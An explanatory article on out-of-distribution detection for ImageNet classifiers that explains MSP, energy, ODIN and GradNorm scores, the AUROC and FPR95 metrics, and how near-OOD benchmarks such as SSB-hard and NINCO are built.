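# How gradient and perturbation out-of-distribution detectors perform on near-distribution benchmarks

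## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when a model receives a kind of input that its training did not cover. For an image classifier, this means detecting pictures that show none of the classes it can name. A system that detects such a picture can pass it to a person or use a cautious default instead of acting on a label that is bound to be wrong. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, mention self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as applications where this is especially important.

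A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, the field's standard training set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, cannot answer "none of these". It has to divide a total probability of 1 among those classes. The classes include "sea lion" but not "fur seal", so when the classifier is given a photograph of a fur seal, it tends to assign much of the probability to "sea lion". *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested a Vision Transformer, a common type of neural network for images, on 91 photographs of the Galápagos fur seal. It used the network's confidence in its top class as the test of familiarity. The cut-off was set so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs would pass, and all 91 fur seal photographs passed too.

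The photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart. Another Vision Transformer, trained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset and with "fur seal" among its classes, identified the animal correctly in 92% of the pictures and mistook it for a sea lion in only 6%. The network that failed was also first trained on ImageNet-21K, before it was fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes.

Leading classifiers such as EVA-02 and ConvNeXt V2 still have no built-in OOD detection (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*). Researchers usually add it afterwards with a post-hoc detector, which leaves the trained classifier unchanged and computes one extra number per image from quantities inside the network. ODIN, which makes small changes to the input, and GradNorm, which uses gradients, are both post-hoc detectors.

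### New classes and new appearances

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows something from one of the training classes, and OOD if it contains none of them, not even in the background. Applying this rule can require knowledge of zoology. Bitterwolf and colleagues accept the northern elephant seal as OOD partly because, unlike a sea lion, it has no external ears. They reject the Sumatran orangutan because, although one keyword for ImageNet's orangutan class names only the Bornean species, another is just "orangutan", which also covers the Sumatran.

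Some recent work instead counts any input the classifier gets wrong as OOD, so a misclassified sea lion would be OOD even if sea lion is a training class. This is a different task, and a detector that does well on one can do poorly on the other. ODIN uses the older definition, in which an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the training classes.

A test image can differ from the training data through semantic shift or covariate shift. In semantic shift, the image shows a class y that had zero probability in training, P(y) = 0, such as the fur seal. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different, so the distribution of images, P(x), changes while the correct label for any given image, P(y | x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images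 and then has to work at night. Under the class-based definition, a sea lion at dusk or in a pencil sketch is still ID, so an ideal detector would accept it but flag even a clear photograph of a fur seal. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a blurry dog.

Many test sets mix the two kinds of shift. Researchers usually take OOD images for an ImageNet classifier from another collection, whose pictures differ from ImageNet's in source and subject matter as well as in class. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) list popular sets of species photographs, scenes and textures that come from very specific domains. They suspect hidden covariate shift even in NINCO, the set of 5,879 hand-checked images that Bitterwolf and colleagues built and that includes the fur seals. A detector can score well on a mixed set by responding to the change of source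 without detecting the new class. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark, had already noted this criticism of the early test sets.

### Three simple scores

A classifier handles an image in two stages. The bulk of the network turns the picture into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. The last layer then multiplies h by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives one number per class, the logits z. A large logit means strong evidence for that class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

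pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities. With three classes and logits of 6, 2 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 0.98 at T = 1 and only 0.44 at T = 10.

The simplest detector is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class:

MSP = maxₖ pₖ

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, as a detection score. The paper cautioned against taking this confidence literally, since its classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score is still usable because unfamiliar images tend to get lower values than familiar ones, even when both values are high. It has been the baseline for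 later methods since.

Two alternatives skip the softmax and work on the logits directly:

maximum logit = maxₖ zₖ

energy score = T · log Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

In the original notation, the energy is the negative of this quantity. The sign is flipped here so that higher means more familiar, as with the other two scores. A calculation with three classes, say sea lion, otter and beaver, shows how the scores differ at T = 1.

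| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | 6 | 6.02 |
| 3, −1, −2 | 0.98 | 3 | 3.02 |
| 6, 6, 1 | 0.50 | 6 | 6.70 |

The logits in the second row are those in the first row minus 3. The evidence for every class is much weaker, but MSP stays the same because it depends only on the gaps between logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be high for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the signal. In the paper's example, an ordinary image and an OOD image get nearly the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

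The third row shows the opposite problem. The image is familiar, but two classes fit it equally well, so MSP drops to a half. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this happens often on ImageNet, where many classes look alike, so the probability spreads over several of them and an ordinary photograph looks out-of-distribution. The maximum logit does not have this problem.

Neither alternative helps much with the fur seal. If a fur seal produces the same logits as a sea lion, no formula that uses only the logits can tell them apart. With the Vision Transformer of Bitterwolf and colleagues, MSP accepted all 91 fur seals, the maximum logit accepted 90 and the energy score accepted 88. On gramophones, an easier class, the differences are real but small in absolute terms. Of 56 photographs, MSP accepted four, the maximum logit accepted one and the energy score accepted none.

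### AUROC and FPR95

To compare detectors, researchers run each one on a set of ID images and a set of OOD images and measure how well its scores separate the two sets. They mostly use two measures. Suppose a detector gives ten images the following invented scores, where a higher score means a more familiar image.

| Image | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sea lion on a beach | ID | 0.99 |
| Barn spider | ID | 0.97 |
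| Bagel | ID | 0.95 |
| Galápagos fur seal | OOD | 0.93 |
| Burrito | ID | 0.90 |
| Donut | OOD | 0.60 |
| Chicken quesadilla | OOD | 0.50 |
| Sea lion, mostly under water | ID | 0.45 |
| Pyramid | OOD | 0.30 |
| Gramophone | OOD | 0.20 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs, and the ID image scores higher in 21 of them. In the other four, the burrito scores lower than the fur seal, and the submerged sea lion scores lower than the fur seal, the donut and the quesadilla. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

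FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. With only five ID images, the detector has to accept all five to reach 95%, which means lowering the threshold to 0.45 to include the submerged sea lion. At that threshold it also accepts the fur seal, the donut and the quesadilla, so FPR95 is 60%.

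One hard ID image, the submerged sea lion, accounts for most of the 60% FPR95. If it had scored 0.70, the detector would have wrongly accepted only the fur seal. FPR95 would have fallen to 20%, while AUROC would have risen from 84% to 92%. The changes in the two measures can differ just as much on real benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared MSP with the energy score on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. Averaged over six OOD test sets, the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six, photographs of house numbers, FPR95 improved by 13 points while AUROC got slightly worse. A claim that a detector "beats the baseline" may therefore hold for only one of the two measures.

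Papers disagree on whether ID or OOD images count as the positives in "false positive". The choice doesn't affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, because swapping the labels and reversing the sign of every score leaves the same pairs in the right order. It does affect FPR95. If OOD images are the positives, the threshold must catch 95% of them, and FPR95 becomes the share of ID images rejected by mistake. In the toy set, the threshold would then sit just above the fur seal's 0.93. The burrito and the submerged sea lion would fall below it, so the same ten scores would give an FPR95 of 40% instead of 60%.

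Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers reporting both quantities under the same name. The OpenOOD benchmark treated ID as positive in its 2022 version and OOD as positive in v1.5. The stated convention also doesn't always show which quantity was computed. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, defines OOD as positive but sets the threshold where 95% of the ID data pass. That ID-based threshold is more practical, because anyone who runs a classifier has ID images to set it with, but not the OOD images the classifier will encounter.

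Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticize AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores. Two detectors can have the same AUROC even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other barely separates them. A slightly misplaced threshold would make the second detector perform badly in use.

### Near and far test sets, and the puzzle

Benchmarks divide their OOD test sets into a harder group, near-OOD, and an easier group, far-OOD. They base this split on content for CIFAR and on measured difficulty for ImageNet. In OpenOOD v1.5, the near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K consists of NINCO and SSB-hard, which is drawn from ImageNet-21K. The far-OOD group consists of plant photographs, textures, and a broad mix of pictures from Open Images.

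ODIN and GradNorm became known for their results on images that look very different from the training data. On the near group for ImageNet, they perform worse than MSP, a baseline that needs one forward pass and no tuning. Other refinements can also perform worse than MSP. With ResNet-50, an older and very common network, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that MSP wrongly accepts 72.4% of OOD images on average across the classes of NINCO, compared with 74.3% for the maximum logit and 77.9% for the energy score.

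Newer detectors have not closed the gap either. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 mislabeled photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. They paired eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 post-hoc detectors, which did not include ODIN or GradNorm. The best pair had an FPR95 of 64.4%. Models that match images with text had an FPR95 of at least 51%.

Similarity of meaning may explain why a method that beats the baseline on easy images loses to it on hard ones. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty of near-OOD images to their overlap in meaning with the training classes, and the fur seal fits that explanation well. If this explanation is right, the failures should be concentrated in classes that are closely related to an ImageNet class.

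Another possibility is that the detectors were responding to image style and source. *COOkeD* (2025) describes far sets as having a marked covariate shift that near sets lack, so such a detector would have little to detect when the images resemble ImageNet's. Yang and colleagues found that modern detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to new classes. If so, the good results on far sets would partly reflect differences in style and source rather than the detection of new classes.

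The tests may also be partly responsible for the gap between near and far results. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several popular OOD sets. In the worst set, more than half of the images they could judge contained ImageNet objects. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is scored as wrong. Some of the earlier papers, including ODIN's, also used test data to choose their settings. If so, removing the images with ImageNet objects and tuning without test data should shrink the gap, or even change which detector scores best.

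## How do ODIN and GradNorm work?

ODIN and GradNorm both use the logits of an ordinary classifier and a gradient. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a calculation. Each slope is the rate at which the result changes when that number changes slightly. Neural network software computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts from the result and works back through the layers. ODIN uses the slopes for the pixels of the image, and GradNorm uses the slopes for the weights of the last layer.

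### ODIN in four steps

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built ODIN by adding two things to MSP: a high temperature and a small change to the image. For an image x, the procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on x and find the top class. Call its softmax probability at temperature T S(x).
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient of log S(x) with respect to every pixel value.
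3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount ε, upward where the slope is positive and downward where it is negative. This gives a new image, x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x)).
4. Run the classifier on x̃ and use its maximum softmax probability, again at temperature T, as the score.

If the score is above the threshold, the detector accepts the image as ID, and the classifier labels the original x as usual.

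In the third step, ODIN alters the image slightly to raise the probability of whichever class already ranks first, so it doesn't need the correct label. This is the opposite of an adversarial attack, which alters an image slightly to lower the probability of the correct class and make the classifier misclassify it.

On a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.0014 changes a pixel by about a third of a gray level in an 8-bit image. Saving the altered image in that format would round the change away.

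Liang and colleagues chose T from ten values between 1 and 1,000, and ε from 21 values between 0 and 0.004, using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test set. Later work often fixes the settings or tries fewer values. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) uses T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014 throughout, because the original method of choosing ε requires labeled OOD images. According to Regmi's *Image based Outlier Synthesis* (2026), OpenOOD tries only 0.0014 and 0.0028 for ε, using separate validation images.

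### What the pixel step adds

Write gᵢ for the slope of log S at pixel value i. If each pixel value changes by a small amount δᵢ, log S changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ. ODIN sets δᵢ to +ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative, so every product comes out as ε|gᵢ|. Adding them up gives

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

The sum of the slopes' absolute values is the L1 norm of the gradient. As long as the slopes stay constant, no other change that keeps every pixel value within ε of the original raises log S more. Even very small slopes can add up, because a 224-by-224-pixel color image has 150,528 values.

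An image can therefore get a high ODIN score because the classifier is confident or because its confidence rises steeply when the pixels change. The perturbation step helps detection only if confidence rises more steeply for ID images than for OOD images. The derivation does not guarantee this, but Liang and colleagues observed that in networks trained on CIFAR-10, ID images tended to have larger gradient norms than most OOD images. The difference remained when they compared images with the same softmax score, which MSP cannot separate.

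Later evidence is mixed on ODIN's assumption that ID images respond more to perturbation. *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (2024) reports that the same level of corruption lowers the classifier's confidence more on ID images than on OOD images. This fits the assumption, but the drop is larger partly because ID images start with higher confidence. *AdaSCALE* (2025) found the opposite pattern inside the network, where small perturbations shift the highest activations more in OOD images than in ID images. The two findings are compatible because activations can shift a lot without changing the confidence much.

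In one case in the original paper, the step hardly helped. Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, into 80 classes for training and 20 to serve as OOD. The best settings for one network, a DenseNet, were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, the smallest nonzero step they tried. That is almost plain MSP, and FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. On crops from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the same network did best with T = 1,000 and a step ten times as large, and FPR95 fell from 72.9% to 22.7%. The paper shows one likely reason for the small gain on CIFAR-100, which is that the network gave very similar outputs for an apple, a training class, and a red pepper, an OOD class.

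### Why the temperature is so high

At T = 1,000 the softmax is nearly flat, which looks like a strange way to read confidence. Its effect becomes clear from an approximation. When T is large, every z/T is small, and the exponential of a small number u is close to 1 + u + u²/2. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, put this into the softmax and obtain, for C classes,

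log S ≈ −log C + (z_max − z̄)/T − Var(z)/(2T²)

Here z_max is the top logit, z̄ is the mean of all the logits and Var(z) is their variance. The first term is the same for every image, and the last shrinks as 1/T², so it hardly matters at T = 1,000. The remaining term is z_max − z̄ divided by a constant. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so without the pixel step ODIN ranks images by z_max − z̄.

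ODIN's advantage over MSP comes from using a large temperature T, which reduces the effect of the variance term. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have a top logit further above the rest, which raises the score. Their remaining logits also tend to be more spread out, which lowers the score when T is small. For example, a dog looks like a cat and not at all like a truck, so an image of a dog has a much higher logit for cat than for truck.

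Suppose a picture of a dog gets logits of 6 for dog, 5.5 for cat and −2.5 for truck, while an OOD picture gets 6, 1.5 and 1.5. Both top logits are 3 above their mean. At T = 1, the dog has an MSP of 0.62 and the OOD picture 0.98, so the OOD picture wrongly scores higher. At T = 1,000, both get 0.33433, so the dog's resemblance to a cat no longer counts against it. Such values are useless as probabilities because they all lie close to 1/C, but they still work for ranking.

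In the CIFAR-10 tests, raising T to about 100 improved detection, and raising it further made little difference, as the formula implies. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature generally helps more than the pixel step does.

However, the top logit minus the mean, like MSP, depends only on the gaps between logits. It is 3 both for the logits 6, 2, 1 and for 3, −1, −2, so a high temperature alone does not let ODIN detect a general drop in the logits.

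The pixel step can still separate two such images. At high temperature the slope of log S is the slope of (z_max − z̄)/T, so the full ODIN score ranks images approximately by

(z_max − z̄) + ε · ‖∇ₓ(z_max − z̄)‖₁

where the double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the L1 norm.

Szymkowiak and colleagues tested how accurate this is by running ODIN on four ImageNet classifiers with T = 1,000 and a step of 0.357 gray levels, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 OOD pictures from Open Images. The score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of the images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size, depending on the classifier and the image set. The slopes flatten well before the step is complete, so ODIN's bonus depends on how fast they flatten as well as on ε times the gradient norm. This rate may differ between ID and OOD images.

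### GradNorm and its two factors

GradNorm leaves the image unchanged. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, start from the distance between the classifier's prediction and complete indecision, in which each of the C classes gets a probability of 1/C. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

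D = −log C − (1/C) · Σₖ log pₖ

D is zero when the prediction is uniform and grows as the prediction concentrates on a few classes. GradNorm backpropagates D to the weights of the last layer and sums the absolute values of the gradients. Images with larger sums are treated as more familiar. The rationale is that ID images produce more peaked predictions and therefore larger gradients, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also gives as the explanation. GradNorm needs no labels, OOD images or tuning.

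The result has a simple closed form. Since log pₖ is the logit zₖ minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) at T = 1, the divergence can also be written as

D = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z̄ − log C

D is the energy score minus the mean logit and a constant. As zₖ rises, the energy score rises at a rate of pₖ and the mean logit at a rate of 1/C, so the slope of D with respect to zₖ is pₖ − 1/C.

The weight that connects feature hᵢ to class k affects D only through zₖ, and it does so in proportion to hᵢ. Its slope is therefore hᵢ(pₖ − 1/C). Summing the absolute values over all features and classes gives

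GradNorm = Σᵢ Σₖ |hᵢ| · |pₖ − 1/C| = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) · (Σₖ |1/C − pₖ|)

The first factor is the feature norm, the total size of the activations that enter the last layer. The second, the output factor, depends only on the predicted probabilities. One forward pass produces both, so GradNorm does not require backpropagation.

The output factor is closely related to MSP. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the total excess above 1/C equals the total shortfall below it. If only the top class is above 1/C, the output factor equals 2(MSP − 1/C), and GradNorm is a shifted and scaled MSP multiplied by the feature norm. With 1,000 classes, 1/C is 0.001, so many classes can exceed it and the factor can behave quite differently from MSP.

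### Both scores on a three-class example

The table below applies both methods to the classes sea lion, otter and beaver, using the same three sets of logits as the comparison of the simple scores. The feature norms and pixel slopes are invented, on the assumption that both are larger for ID images. ODIN uses ε = 0.0014.

| | Clear sea lion (ID) | Unfamiliar animal (OOD) | Sea lion that looks like an otter (ID) |
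|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 6, 2, 1 | 3, −1, −2 | 6, 6, 1 |
| MSP | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Top logit minus mean logit | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| L1 norm of its pixel gradient | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| ODIN, as top minus mean after the step | 3.70 | 3.28 | 2.37 |
| Feature norm | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Output factor | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| GradNorm | 6.42 | 3.85 | 3.30 |

ODIN's step adds 0.0014 × 500 = 0.70 to the clear sea lion's gap of 3.00, but only 0.28 to the unfamiliar animal's gap. At T = 1,000, both images start with a softmax score of 0.33433, and the step raises the sea lion's to 0.33457 and the other animal's to 0.33443. The difference is small, but it is enough to rank the sea lion above the unfamiliar animal, which MSP could not do.

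For GradNorm, suppose the sea lion has three features with values 4, 1 and 0, so that the feature norm is 5. Its probabilities are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, which differ from 1/3 by 0.642, −0.315 and −0.327. Multiplying each feature by each difference gives the nine slopes:

| Feature value | Sea lion | Otter | Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.57 | −1.26 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 0.64 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

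Their absolute values add up to 6.42, or about 5 × 1.28. The unfamiliar animal has the same probabilities but a feature norm of 3, so its sum is 3.85.

How both methods rank these two images depends entirely on the assumed slopes and features. If the unfamiliar animal had the steeper slopes and stronger features instead, both would rank it above the sea lion.

The sea lion that resembles an otter scores below the OOD animal on both methods, partly because there are only three classes. With 1,000 classes, one logit at 15 and the rest at 0, MSP is 1.00. If a second logit rises to 15, MSP drops to 0.50, but the top logit minus the mean falls only from 14.985 to 14.970, and GradNorm's output factor only from 1.997 to 1.996.

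### Which gradients work best

Huang and colleagues tested the design on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, with four OOD sets of species photographs, scenes and textures. They compared gradients from different parts of the network. Block 1 is the group of layers closest to the input image. The results are percentages averaged over the four sets.

| Weights that supply the gradient | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
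| Block 1 | 76.41 | 73.52 |
| Block 2 | 76.63 | 74.34 |
| Block 3 | 78.11 | 71.73 |
| Block 4 | 85.11 | 65.07 |
| All parameters | 81.14 | 69.35 |
| Last layer | 86.31 | 54.70 |

The gradient of the last layer alone separated ID from OOD images better than the gradient over all parameters, which includes earlier layers that separate them less well. Multiplying the two factors of the last-layer gradient, the feature norm and the output factor, gave an AUROC of 86.31%, compared with 74.65% for the feature norm alone and 81.66% for the output factor alone.

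Unlike ODIN, GradNorm did best at T = 1, and its AUROC fell to 76.75% at T = 1,024. A high temperature can lower AUROC by changing the order of the scores, since the output factor becomes proportional to the average distance of all the logits from their mean and the top logit loses its special role. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the output factor shrinking toward zero, but shrinking by itself cannot be the cause, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. At T = 0.0625, nearly every prediction is close to certain, so the output factor is almost constant, and AUROC was 74.74%, practically the same as for the feature norm alone.

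Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm, which gives the largest slopes more weight by squaring them before adding, lowered the average AUROC to 79.00%. On textures, however, a norm with exponent 0.8 reached 92.07%, against 81.07% for L1.

Another test replaced the uniform target with the network's predicted class. The L1 norm of the last-layer gradient is then 2(1 − MSP) times the feature norm. For a typical ID image, the feature norm is large but 1 − MSP is small, so the two factors offset each other. Huang and colleagues found that the ID and OOD scores overlapped heavily in this version. On one of the scene sets, its FPR95 was 48.35 points worse than with the uniform target.

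In its ImageNet experiments, the GradNorm paper set ε, the size of ODIN's pixel perturbation, to 0 because perturbing the images brought no further improvement. Its ODIN baseline therefore ranks images by the top logit minus the mean logit and uses no gradient.

### Does GradNorm need a gradient?

The factorization raises doubts about whether GradNorm's success depends on gradients at all. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) identified the output factor as twice the total variation distance, another standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and tested it separately. They used three small datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Each served as ID with each of the other two as OOD, giving six pairs. They also repeated Huang and colleagues' ImageNet test. The table gives average AUROC in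 percent.

| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| Energy score | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| Output factor alone | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Feature norm × energy score | 89.6 | 87.9 |

On the small datasets, GradNorm fell behind even MSP. The output factor alone beat GradNorm on five of the six pairs, so multiplying by the feature norm usually made detection worse. With MNIST as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, for example, the output factor's AUROC was 97.4% and GradNorm's was 89.6%. The exception was CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where GradNorm reached 99.5% and the output factor 94.8%. Whether the feature norm helps evidently depends on which images the detector has to separate.

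Igoe and colleagues also tested a popular explanation of why gradients should be informative. In an earlier method, Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib used the same divergence as GradNorm but expected the opposite result, that an unfamiliar image would produce larger gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle it. If so, the layers that extract features should carry much of the signal. Igoe and colleagues designed a score for which this should hold by combining the test image with one training image from each class. On the small datasets, gradients from the whole network gave an AUROC of 78.7%, compared with 92.5% for gradients from the last layer alone.

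On ImageNet the feature norm helped, and GradNorm beat its output factor alone by almost five points. But multiplying the feature norm by the energy score, which requires no gradient, did even better on all four OOD sets. Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm's strength comes from combining the size of the features with the shape of the prediction. Their ImageNet evidence for the feature norm is all from species photographs, scenes and textures, so it doesn't show whether unfamiliar images that closely resemble ImageNet's also have smaller features.

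## What makes a test set near?

Researchers use "near" in at least three ways. In *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023) call an OOD image near if its class is similar in meaning to the training classes. *OpenOOD* separates near from far by appearance. Its near sets have only a semantic shift, while its far sets also have an obvious covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues use the terms for difficulty, treating "near" and "far" as equivalent to "hard" and "easy". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines near images as both close to the training set and difficult to detect.

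A test set can be near in style without being near in meaning. In the MNIST benchmark of *OpenOOD*, small grayscale pictures of clothing count as near to handwritten digits because the two have similar background styles. CIFAR-10, which includes pictures of frogs, counts as far, even though a frog is no further in meaning from a digit than a shirt is.

### Grouping by content: CIFAR

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by what the pictures show. When one CIFAR dataset is ID, the near sets are the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet, which all show specific objects, such as bottles or apples. The far sets for both are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the team left out 1,203 TinyImageNet pictures and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with the training classes.

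CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection, so they have different classes but their pictures hardly differ in appearance. The far sets differ from CIFAR in both subject and low-level statistics such as color and texture. If a detector does worse on the near group, the cause could be the closer subject matter, the closer appearance or both.

Grouping test sets by content doesn't assume that near images are harder to detect, so the scores can be used to test whether they are. MSP, ODIN and GradNorm all had a lower AUROC on the near group than on the far group for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, all three did slightly better on the near group, MSP by 2.5 points.

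### The five sets for ImageNet

The ImageNet-1K benchmark in OpenOOD v1.5 uses 45,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set as ID images and five OOD sets.

| Group | Set | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 classes from ImageNet-21K |
| Near | NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes, more than half of them species |
| Far | iNaturalist | 10,000 | 110 plant species |
| Far | Textures | 5,640 in the full collection | 47 kinds of pattern, such as stripes |
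| Far | OpenImage-O | 17,632, of which 1,763 serve for tuning | a broad mix from Open Images |

Zhang and colleagues left out two sets that Liang and colleagues had used to test ODIN, because obvious image artifacts made detection trivial.

A group's score is the unweighted average of the AUROCs on its sets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard despite having only about an eighth as many images. The two sets were also built very differently, SSB-hard using a tree of word meanings and NINCO by people looking at pictures.

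### SSB-hard: distance in a tree of meanings

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to test whether a classifier notices new classes, rather than changes in how images look. The benchmark uses WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. ImageNet's classes are nodes in this tree. For example, "elephant" sits below "placental", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". The distance between two classes is the length of the path between their nodes. Fur seals and sea lions are both eared seals, so the path between them has two steps, one up to "eared seal" and one down.

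The selection had three steps:

1. Take a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes, and set aside the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.
2. For each remaining class, add up its distances to all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.
3. Sort the classes by this total, and choose 1,000 close ones as the hard split and 1,000 distant ones as the easy split.

Each split has 50,000 images. OpenOOD v1.5 uses 980 of the hard classes.

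Because the distances are summed, a class can rank as close without closely resembling any ImageNet class. A class that is 2 steps from one ImageNet class and 14 steps from the other 999 has a total of 13,988. A class that is 10 steps from every ImageNet class has no close relative, but it ranks as closer because its total is 10,000. Classes near crowded parts of the tree, such as the part containing ImageNet's more than 100 dog breeds, tend to have lower totals. So do general categories, which sit higher in the tree and have shorter paths to distant branches. SSB-hard is therefore an imperfect test of the idea that detectors fail when an unfamiliar class looks like a familiar one, as the fur seal does.

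Vaze and colleagues measured similarity more directly for a set of bird species. Each picture had labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They averaged the labels for each species and compared the averages of unfamiliar species with those of familiar ones. No such labels were available for ImageNet.

Tree distance predicted difficulty. With a ResNet-50 and the maximum logit as the score, AUROC was 78.7% on the easy split and 72.8% on the hard one. When Vaze and colleagues instead increased the number of randomly chosen OOD classes from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. Both splits come from the same image collection, and the tree alone determined which classes went into each. The gap of almost six points therefore reflects the classes themselves, and the selection method did not guarantee it.

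However, a class chosen by its label can have its own node in the tree and still overlap with an ImageNet class. For instance, Bitterwolf and colleagues found rainbow lorikeets in SSB, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class.

### NINCO: 64 classes checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that no automatic filter could produce a test set that was both clean and difficult, because the filter would have to be an excellent OOD detector. For NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), they inspected every picture themselves.

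They began with named classes from existing datasets or websites. They used WordNet's definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia to rule out classes, such as the Sumatran orangutan, that could fall under a keyword of an ImageNet class. They looked for varied and challenging classes rather than choosing at random, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might be shown. Difficulty therefore influenced the choice here too.

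Then they went through the images one by one. Since nobody can remember all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the screen showed the five that a Vision Transformer rated most likely for each image. They removed an image if any ImageNet object was even partly visible, or if they could not tell. They also removed images in which the OOD object itself was missing, such as photographs of animal tracks. For most earlier datasets, paid crowd workers or students had done this kind of work.

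The 64 classes come from the following places:

| Source | Classes |
|---|---|
| Species, a dataset of photographs from iNaturalist | 35 |
| iNaturalist, collected directly | 2 |
| Other websites, such as Flickr | 8 |
| Food-101, dishes | 7 |
| Caltech-101, everyday objects and animals | 4 |
| MYNURSINGHOME, objects in nursing homes | 4 |
| Places, scenes | 3 |
| ImageNet-21K | 1 |

Only one of NINCO's classes comes from the ImageNet family. ImageNet's creators searched the web for variations of each class's keywords and had people verify the results. On iNaturalist, people upload pictures to document organisms they have found, so the framing and backgrounds may differ. Yang and colleagues suspect a covariate shift in NINCO, partly because its images were collected differently from ImageNet's and partly because it has few images and classes. They therefore built their own set from ImageNet-21K.

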